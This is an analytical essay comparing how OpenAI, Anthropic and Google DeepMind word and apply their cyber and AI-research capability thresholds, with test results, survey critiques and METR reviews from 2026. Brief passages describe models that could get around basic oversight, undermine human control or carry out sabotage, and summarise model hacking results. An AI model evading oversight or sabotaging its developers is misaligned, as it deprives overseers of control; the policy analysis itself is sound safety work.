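| Phrase | A result that clearly meets it | A result that would divide readers |
|---|---|---|
| "existing bottlenecks" | A gang limited to ten break-ins a month by a lack of skilled staff now manages a thousand | The same gang now manages fifteen |
| "reasonably hardened" | A company network with up-to-date software and a security team that responds within minutes | A small firm that installs updates promptly but has nobody watching for intruders |
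| "operationally relevant" | A flaw that gives outsiders control of software most large companies use | A flaw in a little-used web application that works only for someone with a password |
| "many" critical systems | Working exploits for dozens of systems that hospitals, banks and power grids rely on | Working exploits for three |
| "without human intervention" | A person types in a goal and returns to find the attack finished | A person notices that the model attacked the wrong version and asks it to try again |

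"Existing" has no date, unlike the 2021 baseline for biology. If it meant "existing when OpenAI tests the model", a new model could not remove a bottleneck that an earlier model had already removed. OpenAI evidently doesn't read the word that way, because it has continued to treat new models as High.

"Hardened" is ambiguous as well as vague. It can describe a network whose defenders watch for intruders, or software, such as a browser, with strong built-in protections. A target can be hardened in one sense but not the other. For example, a closely watched network may run old software with many vulnerabilities. OpenAI has used the word in both senses when applying its thresholds. An example would make the term clearer, like the one in Meta's first framework, which described a well-protected corporate network as one with, for instance, all updates installed and multi-factor login.

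### Attackers who get stronger but stay in charge

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critique of the 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one extremely high. It also objects to the word "automating", because models might "massively boost" human attackers before being able to replace them. For example, a model might help five criminals break into 200 companies a month instead of ten, but one of them would still have to direct each attack. The model would not have automated any attack from end to end, even though the damage had increased twentyfold.

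The best reply is that "including" makes automation only an example. On that reading, the model removed a bottleneck by ending the gang's shortage of skilled labour. OpenAI has sometimes described the High level this broadly. According to Particle News, it warned that upcoming models might reach High, where they could enable working zero-day exploits or "assist" stealthy intrusions into companies. But when OpenAI applied the threshold, it treated the two kinds of automation as the routes to severe harm and tested models working by themselves. The objection is stronger at Critical, where the condition about flaws explicitly excludes human intervention.

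Google DeepMind's wording largely avoids this problem. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, the cyber threshold covered models that give enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The criminals in the example would count if their attacks did enough damage, whoever was directing them. The framework doesn't define "high-impact", "uplift" or "severe", and the last two are also undefined in its biology thresholds. OpenAI's conditions are easier to test, but some dangerous models don't meet them.

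Anthropic's current policy has no separate cyber threshold, so there is no wording to argue over. But the policy also doesn't commit Anthropic in advance to act at any particular level of hacking ability.

### The first High models

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. It had used the same precautionary reasoning in biology. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was more definite, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

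OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
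| Finding and using flaws | Professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| Automating whole attacks | 15 scenarios in simulated networks | 8 passed | 12 passed |
| Consistency | Flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High because it wasn't consistent enough. On the consistency test, though, the two models were only three percentage points apart, which is about one of the 34 challenges OpenAI ran. The improvement in the network scenarios was much larger.

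OpenAI acknowledged that the tests also differed from the threshold. The threshold refers to "reasonably hardened targets", but the simulated networks were not yet hardened, because they had no defences or monitoring that might disrupt an attack. It also refers to "operationally relevant" flaws, but OpenAI considered flaws in web applications less broadly relevant to real operations than flaws in operating systems. OpenAI therefore called success on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. The results gave it a reason for precaution but could not have shown that the model had crossed the threshold.

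A month later, OpenAI also treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in cybersecurity, the first general-purpose model it had treated this way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model passed 11 of the 15 network scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex, and still met the company's requirement for each test. The passing mark for the network test is therefore at most 11.

### How OpenAI ruled out Critical

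OpenAI treated GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as High but ruled out Critical. OpenAI had the model search for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. Here "hardened" referred to the software's own protections, not to defenders watching a network. GPT-5.5 searched for days and found promising leads, but it did not produce a working exploit of critical severity for any of the software in its standard configuration. OpenAI concluded that the model was limited mainly by its judgement about which leads deserved more work and how to turn a crash into an attack.

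This is reasonable evidence that GPT-5.5 could not meet the condition about flaws on its own. But an experienced hacker could supply the judgement the model lacked, and a test of whether the model can "independently" produce an exploit doesn't measure what the two could do together. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it gave significant uplift to novices and moderately skilled operators, and could also assist highly skilled ones.

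OpenAI's argument about whole attacks was weaker. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 network scenarios, yet OpenAI concluded that the model could not devise and carry out "novel strategies", because it had done poorly at finding and exploiting new flaws. OpenAI therefore treated new flaws as a requirement for novel strategies. But the framework's examples of novel operations also include new methods of command and control, the means by which attackers direct machines they have taken over. A model could invent such a method without discovering any flaw.

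Better support for OpenAI's conclusion came from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In one of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. The institute judged that the model might be able to attack small company networks with weak security once someone had gained access. Such networks are not "hardened" in any ordinary sense.

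GPT-5.6 Sol, the next flagship model, came closer. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Irregular reported that the model solved 19 of 197 challenges involving current software and hardware. It found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including a database system and a mobile operating system. OpenAI did not rate Sol Critical, because it again failed to produce a complete working exploit by itself in the company's browser tests, and Irregular still saw limitations against hardened targets. A reader who focused on "zero-day exploits" might have called the same results Critical. When OpenAI announced the model, it cautioned that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

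### Astra

On 7 August 2026, less than a month after publishing the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restated both conditions but did not indicate which Astra might meet. Eleven days later, OpenAI still called the evidence "preliminary". On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI made a positive finding, whereas it had first treated a model as High only as a precaution.

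Part of the evidence came from tests on a browser and the kernel, or core, of an operating system. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or directions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the released product's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

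OpenAI did not say which condition Astra met. Its plain-language summary is a looser version of the condition about flaws. OpenAI wrote that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems" without "a person guiding each step". The summary omits "critical" and "of all severity levels", and replaces "without human intervention" with a phrase that allows some intervention.

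In the browser test, for example, a person noticed that Astra had attacked an easier version and told it to try again. The person gave no technical help, so most readers would probably still call the attack autonomous, but it was not entirely free of human intervention. The operating-system result is less ambiguous, since OpenAI reported no such correction in that test.

It is harder to tell whether Astra met the requirement for "many" systems. OpenAI described its own expert tests in detail for only two targets. In Irregular's broader tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Yet Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results support OpenAI's conclusion if "hardened" means ordinary products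 with strong protections, but count against Critical if it means what Irregular calls "fully hardened". The framework does not define the boundary between "reasonably hardened" and "hardened", or between "hardened" and "fully hardened".

OpenAI might have found its case easier to make under the condition about whole attacks, which does not mention "many" or "critical" systems. Irregular reported that Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. But those scenarios may not have involved hardened targets or novel strategies, and breaking into a browser is often only one step in an attack.

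The evidence as a whole makes OpenAI's decision reasonable, particularly since tests can underestimate what a model could do with more time or better tools. However, because the threshold's conditions are joined by "or", OpenAI could make the decision without choosing one, so outsiders learned little about how many systems count as "many".

### What "halt further development" required

The framework's table of thresholds requires OpenAI to "halt further development" when a model reaches Critical, until the company has specified suitable safeguards. The main text requires only safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, which suggests that work can continue once these are in place.

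In practice, OpenAI followed something closer to the main text. On 7 August it paused only the internal Astra activities that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development, as the framework required. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the requirements, but a significant number of other tasks were still paused. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that the model met the threshold.

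Whether this complied with the instruction depends partly on when Astra "reached" Critical. If Astra reached it only when OpenAI made its determination, the new safeguards were already in place and no halt was needed. If the precautionary finding of 7 August was enough, a literal reading of the instruction would have required all development of Astra to stop.

The length of such a halt would then depend on what "specified" means. If it only means writing the safeguards down, the halt could have ended the day it began, because OpenAI listed its new controls in the same announcement on 7 August. If it means settling and testing a complete standard, the halt could have lasted weeks.

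OpenAI did more than the loosest of these readings requires, because it delayed some work on Astra until the controls were in place, not just written down. Other work continued, so "halt" is a poor description. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns, although the Hugging Face break-in also contributed.

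## What would count as automating or dramatically accelerating AI research?

Thresholds for AI research and development (AI R&D) concern a model that helps its own developer build better models, which might then speed up the work again. These thresholds don't involve an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), the danger is that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than the company's oversight can identify and deal with them.

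Actor terms cause less trouble here than in biology because the people getting help are the company's own researchers. Evidence is also easier to get. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders may work much harder than the company's testers to elicit dangerous abilities from a model. But Google doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own rate of progress as evidence.

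The hard part is deciding how much faster research has to go, and faster than what. Anthropic has given five answers since October 2024.

### Five versions of Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic (2024) introduced the threshold in version 2.0 of its policy and downgraded autonomous replication from a threshold to a checkpoint. A model would cross the threshold if it could "fully automate" the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling. Effective scaling combines growth in the computing power used for training with improvements that get more out of the same computing power.

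| Version | Automation | Acceleration | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | An entry-level researcher, judged on "representative tasks" | Two years of growth in effective training compute within one year | Average pace of 2018 to 2024 |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same job, now a separate threshold | The same, now a separate threshold | The same |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No separate test | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | The same period |
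| 3.1, April 2026 | All research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities | The pace expected without significant AI contributions |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same | The same | That pace, and also the fastest extended pace seen without such contributions |

The March 2025 split made it clearer what crossing a threshold would mean. In version 2.0, a single threshold covered both a model that could do a junior researcher's job and a model that doubled the speed of the whole field. The split gave each its own threshold, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept them separate.

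However, the split version no longer mentioned "representative tasks", which had linked "fully automate" to a test. Anthropic kept an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that fell short of the checkpoint was below both thresholds, but one that passed it had not necessarily crossed either.

"Entry-level" also describes a job that changes, and Anthropic never tied it to a year. If models take over most of the coding, a company will presumably hire juniors for the work that models do badly. A model could then do everything a junior researcher did in 2024 and still not "fully automate" the job as it exists in 2026.

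In February 2026, Anthropic removed this lower threshold, two weeks after conceding how subjective ruling it out had become. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead described AI that could fully automate, or "otherwise dramatically accelerate", the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. The policy included a test only for AI research, so a model that transformed weapons research but did little for AI research would match the general description without meeting the test.

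Version 3.0 also dropped the phrase "effective training compute", which had specified what was supposed to double. Without it, the doubling could refer to either progress or productivity, an ambiguity that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) removed in April.

Since the April version, the threshold has also required that automation be plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the acceleration. The 2024 threshold required a model to "cause" the acceleration, but its definition mentioned only growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model, which companies could have produced by buying far more chips.

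The July revision clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Replacing the whole research staff

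One of the two ways Anthropic can cross the threshold under the July test is to have models that could fully substitute for its "entire set" of research scientists and research engineers at competitive costs, which Anthropic explains as "within a factor of 5". If the research staff cost $400 million a year, models that could do all their work for $2 billion a year would count.

A limit of five times the price is generous, since few buyers would call that competitive. It makes the threshold easier to reach, and it is sensible if the cost of running models keeps falling. If the cost halved every year, a fivefold gap would close in a little over two years.

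"Entire set" is much stricter. A model that could replace 95% of the researchers, but not the few who choose the company's research directions, would not count. It might still cross the threshold the other way, by speeding up research enough to double progress.

### Why double the pace means 81 times, not 18

For a doubling to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, compared with two baselines. It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automating research or engineering, such that continuing the trend "seems likely" to accelerate progress even more.

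In a footnote, Anthropic explains that the rate has doubled when a single year brings the progress that would normally take two. In its example, the computing power behind models triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Over two normal years it grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so the rate of progress has doubled if effective scale grows 81-fold in one year.

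Growth in effective scale compounds, so doubling the pace means growing more than 18-fold in a year. At the normal pace, effective scale grows 18-fold in about 1.3 years, so 18-fold growth in one year is only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

In this example, if automation speeds up work on algorithms but can't make chip factories produce more, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. Computing power would still triple in a year, so algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. That is three normal years of progress on algorithms, since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3.

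The result depends heavily on the baseline. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that effective scale had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. It multiplied 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training. The last figure was an "informal estimate". Doubling that pace means growth of 35², or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. If the informal figure were 2 instead of 3, the threshold would be about 550-fold, and if it were 4, about 2,200-fold. Growth of 81-fold is double the normal pace in the newer example, but only about 1.2 times the normal pace in this one.

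### Twice the productivity, less than twice the progress

Anthropic warns in the same footnote that doubling researchers' productivity is a different idea, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its results.

In a hypothetical ten-week project, researchers spend four weeks writing code and studying results, and six waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes the researchers twice as productive, their four weeks become two and the project takes eight weeks, so progress is 1.25 times as fast. If AI makes them ten times as productive, the project takes 6.4 weeks, and progress is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if they worked instantly, the project would take six weeks, so no increase in their speed could double the pace.

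They could run more projects at once, but only if the company has spare chips. An AI that chose better experiments might also shorten the six weeks, though that would require better judgement as well as speed.

Research can also have diminishing returns. If the rate of progress grows with the square root of research effort when the supply of chips is fixed, doubling productivity makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the rate of progress would require quadrupling productivity.

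In both examples, models would reach the productivity version of the threshold well before the progress version. When Anthropic chose the progress version in April 2026, it wrote that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. That is fair if Anthropic had always meant progress, but for a reader who took the February wording to mean productivity, the edit raised the threshold considerably.

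### Faster than what?

Today's pace of AI research can be compared with its past pace (a historical baseline) or with the pace it would have today without AI (a counterfactual baseline). Anthropic used the historical baseline until April 2026, then switched to the counterfactual one, and has required both since July.

The invented cases below set the past pace at 1 and assume that every version measures progress in the same way.

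| Situation | Pace without AI | Actual pace | Twice the past pace (2024 to February 2026) | Twice the pace without AI (April 2026) | Both (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a steady pace | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI outweighs a slowdown | 0.6 | 1.2 | No | Yes | No |
| AI partly offsets a steeper slowdown | 0.4 | 0.9 | No | Yes | No |
| Extra spending does most of the work | 1.5 | 2.1 | Yes | No | No |

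In the second case, research would have slowed to 0.6 times its past pace without AI, perhaps because chips were scarce or the easy ideas had run out. AI doubles that to 1.2. The doubling meets the April test but fails the July test, which requires twice the past pace.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that such a trend may continue. If other factors keep slowing research about as much as AI speeds it up, there is no runaway acceleration. This is a reasonable argument, but the slowdown could also end, so the test depends on the chip market as well as on what the models can do. Suppose that new chip factories open and the pace without AI returns to 1. If AI still doubles the pace, the actual pace jumps to 2 and Anthropic crosses the threshold, even though its models have not improved.

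Any set of inputs that meets the July comparison also meets the April one. Anthropic also required in April only that a continuing trend "could" lead to greater acceleration, but since July this has to seem likely. Both changes make the threshold harder to cross.

The historical baseline is the fastest average pace over at least three model generations, so one unusually fast generation does not set it alone. If three generations progressed at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.8, their average is 1.2 and the required pace is double that, or 2.4. If the fastest single generation were the baseline, the required pace would be 3.6. Anthropic does not define "generation", so Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 could count as three generations or as three versions of one.

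The baseline also includes only progress made without "significant" AI contributions. This stops the standard from rising as AI speeds up research, but someone has to decide which years qualify. Programmers were using AI to complete lines of code as early as 2021, and Anthropic does not say when such help became significant.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for both automation and acceleration, but they set them at different levels.

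| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with | Could a company cross it before research speeds up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could replace all researchers at up to five times the cost | Its own research staff | Yes |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Progress doubles | Past pace and pace without AI | Yes, if it expects the doubling |
| OpenAI, High | Impact equal to a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Yes |
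| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Human researchers | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | A new model generation in a fifth of the time, "sustainably for several months" | Equivalent progress in 2024 | No |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | AI progress "substantially accelerating" | "historical rates" | No |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | A model can do the work of "any team" improving AI at Google, at roughly comparable cost | Google's own teams | Yes |

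OpenAI's High level is close to the productivity reading that Anthropic rejected. Giving every researcher an assistant would roughly double the workforce, minus the time spent supervising. In the ten-week project above, that would make progress at most 1.25 times as fast. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it describes High as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". Anthropic has had no comparable early level since February 2026, although it says adding one may be sensible.

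The 2024 baseline keeps OpenAI's standard from moving as its staff get used to better tools. It is less clear how anyone would measure the equivalent of an assistant. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. That sounds like three assistants per researcher, but the agents could be doing some work that nobody would have paid a person to do. The figure also counts work done, so it can't show how much faster the models are improving.

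OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical, a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months, is far more demanding than Anthropic's doubling. The framework's example is the step from the model o1 to its successor o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies that the original step took about 20. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would produce three generations in about 12 weeks, which is 60 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace. It would have made more than a year's worth of progress before it could use this indicator to confirm that it had crossed the threshold.

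The leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, should give an earlier warning, but "superhuman" could mean better than a typical research scientist or better than the best one. OpenAI also equates Critical with "fully automated AI R&D", which fits neither indicator exactly. A superhuman scientist might still need human engineers, and people working with AI could reach a fivefold speed-up without automating everything. In a later policy statement, OpenAI described fully autonomous self-improvement as AI systems that "independently drive successive generations", which would exclude a fivefold speed-up with people still in charge.

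Google's acceleration level specifies neither an amount of acceleration nor a period for "historical rates". Without a fixed period, the baseline could rise with each year's progress. If research sped up by 20% a year, each annual increase might not look substantial, but the pace would have doubled after four years. The level applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development, so it can't provide advance warning, although Google sets separate alert thresholds slightly earlier.

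The word "any" in Google DeepMind's automation level is ambiguous. The more natural reading is that the model can do the work of whichever team one picks, including the best, which makes the level similar to Anthropic's "entire set". But "any" could also mean at least one team, and a company may have a small team with fairly routine work. Even under the first reading, the cost limits differ. A model that did everything at four times the cost of the staff would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's.

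### What became of autonomy

Companies used to give more prominence to autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction. Google DeepMind (2024) listed it as a domain separate from machine learning research. OpenAI had a Model Autonomy category, which it divided in 2025. Self-improvement kept High and Critical levels. OpenAI considered the threat models for long-range autonomy and autonomous replication less mature, so it made them research categories, which have neither level.

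Google now has a lower level for "stealth and situational awareness", which covers models that understand their circumstances well enough to get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when Google "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control. In other cases, companies have added this kind of precaution when applying a threshold, but Google's definition includes it, so a lack of evidence is enough for a model to reach the level. The term "significantly" remains undefined.

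Anthropic's nearest equivalent depends on how people use a model as well as what it can do. It covers systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, have a "moderate capacity" for autonomous operation and subterfuge, and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The same model might meet this description at a company that lets it train its successors, but not at one that uses it only to answer customers' questions.

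### The words that remain open

Anthropic's July 2026 test is the most detailed of these thresholds, but several of its terms still require judgement.

| Wording | What it leaves open | Effect of a loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| "expect" | How soon, and with what confidence | Easier to cross |
| "plausible" that automation is responsible | Whether a 20% chance is enough | Easier to cross |
| "substantially attributable" | Whether automation must explain most of the doubling or only a fair part | Easier to cross |
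| "seems likely" to accelerate further | Whether this means more likely than not | Easier to cross |
| "aggregate capabilities" | Which abilities count, and on what scale | Could go either way |

A company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold would have to read most of these words strictly. "Plausible" sets a low standard of proof, which helps because nobody can rerun a year of research without AI for comparison.

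How much the "substantially attributable" condition matters depends on how Anthropic estimates the pace of progress without AI. If the estimate includes all of today's chips and staff, a doubling means that AI accounts for at least half of the progress, and the condition adds little. If Anthropic extends an older trend, a company could double its progress by buying chips. In the footnote's example, computing power might grow 27 times while algorithms improve only three times, which also makes 81. Only the requirement that the progress be substantially attributable to automation would then keep this from counting.

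"Aggregate capabilities" is the least settled term. The footnote uses effective scale, but only as an example. Suppose that Anthropic used an index of test scores, that the index normally rises ten points a year, and that each further increase in scale adds slightly fewer points. If effective scale grew 81-fold in one year, the index might rise by 17 points, so progress would have doubled in effective scale but not in test scores. Progress might also double in programming, where a computer can check the answers, but hardly change in other fields.

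It is also unclear whose progress counts. The 2024 wording referred to the world's most capable model, while the current wording refers to "the pace of AI progress". On a literal reading, Anthropic would meet the acceleration test if a competitor automated its own research and doubled the pace of the whole industry, even if none of Anthropic's models were involved.

"Expect" has no time limit. If expecting AI to double the pace of research by 2035 were enough, Anthropic would probably have crossed the threshold when it wrote it. A company that relied only on observation, however, might need a full year of data before it could act. The word mattered in November 2026, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026)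 reported that five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models.

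## What happened when Anthropic applied its AI research threshold in 2026?

In February 2026, Anthropic found that its best model had not crossed its AI research threshold. Nine months later, the company declared the threshold met. It had rewritten the threshold three times in between, so the criteria behind the two findings were not quite the same.

### Sixteen members of staff

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February, its lower AI research threshold was still the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Automated tests could no longer show whether a model could do this. The special edition of the newsletter *The Memo* on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reproduced a system card passage in which Anthropic wrote that the model had "saturated" most of these tests, meaning that it scored too close to the maximum for them to be useful.

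One group of tests, which included scaled-down versions of research projects that Anthropic's staff had worked on, still had a cut-off. A score below 0.6 would have helped rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the tests could no longer rule this out, but the score did not show that the model was as good as a junior researcher. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026, the 0.6 cut-off was based on the judgement of the person who designed the tests.

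Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, whom it asked whether there was a better than 50% chance that, within three months and with improved tools, Opus 4.6 could be a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. They noted that the model couldn't manage an ambiguous task for a week on its own and didn't know enough about the organisation to decide what mattered most. Anthropic was referring largely to opinions like these when it called its assessments "more subjective than we would like".

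The question made "fully automate" easier to apply, but it also set a low standard for ruling out that a model had reached the threshold. An employee who thought there was a 45% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague would have counted as a "no", though few people would consider that chance low enough to rule it out. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic had applied stronger safeguards when it could not rule out that a model needed them.

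Anthropic also made it less important to determine whether a model had crossed the threshold. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, and that each report would meet the standard its policy required above the threshold. Anthropic explained that it did not want its compliance to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what models could do. This was a sensible precaution, but the meaning of the threshold was still unclear.

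The analyst Peter Wildeford criticized the assessment. He found Anthropic's justifications flimsy and objected that Claude models had done much of the evaluation. Mowshowitz relayed these concerns in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

### "An easier or different threshold"

METR reviewed the part of the February risk report on automated research. In its May summary, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

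The survey was less unanimous than it looked, because five of the 16 people had at first given the model a higher chance, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had either been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. So some of Anthropic's own technical staff had a different threshold in mind from the one the company meant, although they were judging a job they presumably knew well.

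One of the five never directly answered the intended question. METR pointed out that the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, the follow-up would not have revealed it. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, but it noted that people may be more reluctant to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

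METR's more serious objection was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results would have been the same whether everyone thought the chance was 1% or 49%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted more neutral wording, because Anthropic told staff in the survey that their answers were one of its main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

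Even a perfect survey about junior researchers would have covered only part of the threshold. By the time Anthropic published the risk report, version 3.0 of its policy had changed the threshold from automating an entry-level job to fully automating or dramatically accelerating the work of whole research teams. A model that can't replace a junior researcher presumably can't replace a whole team, so the survey was relevant to full automation. It was much less informative about acceleration. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the research direction. This would not be full automation, but it could still speed up progress enormously.

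Anthropic had some evidence about whether progress was accelerating. It estimated how much more computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one, and concluded with low confidence that progress had been "relatively steady" over the previous year or so.

The survey also asked staff how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. Their estimates of the gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as productive. If version 3.0 meant that productivity, rather than progress, had to double, the median estimate would have put Opus 4.6 right at the threshold in February. METR doubted that people can judge such gains accurately, because of its experience with trials of AI coding tools, but the median shows that this ambiguity could have affected a real case.

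### From "less confidence" to "less than a factor of 2"

In April, Claude Mythos Preview was a harder case. Anthropic found that the model had improved faster than the previous trend but, according to *Section 2*, credited this to advances by human researchers. It again concluded that the model was below the threshold, though with "less confidence than for any prior model", according to a system card passage quoted by a commenter in a forum thread started by andsoitis. Its main reason for this conclusion was that its staff used the model every day and did not find it close to replacing researchers, particularly senior ones. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to explain the basis for this judgement to outsiders.

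Anthropic rewrote the threshold again before publishing its next *Risk Report* in August 2026. The report covered Mythos 5 and a stronger unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

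Anthropic publicly concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025. However, Zinner quotes Anthropic's view that AI models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing" up to 15 July.

The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

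METR, which had access to the private version, used one of Anthropic's leading indicators to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97. The phrase "less than a factor of 2" would also describe 1.2, so few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In the example in Anthropic's policy, doubling the pace of progress means 81-fold growth in a year. A factor of 1.97 means about 76-fold growth, and probably no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the difference.

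In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR also found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. These views are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of crossing at 35% can call it plausible and still think it unlikely. But the threshold doesn't specify how probable a crossing must be before it should count as one, so neither view settles the question.

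### METR's own estimate

On 5 November, the same day as its review, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had invited the researchers in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let the team use its models for free. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

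The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
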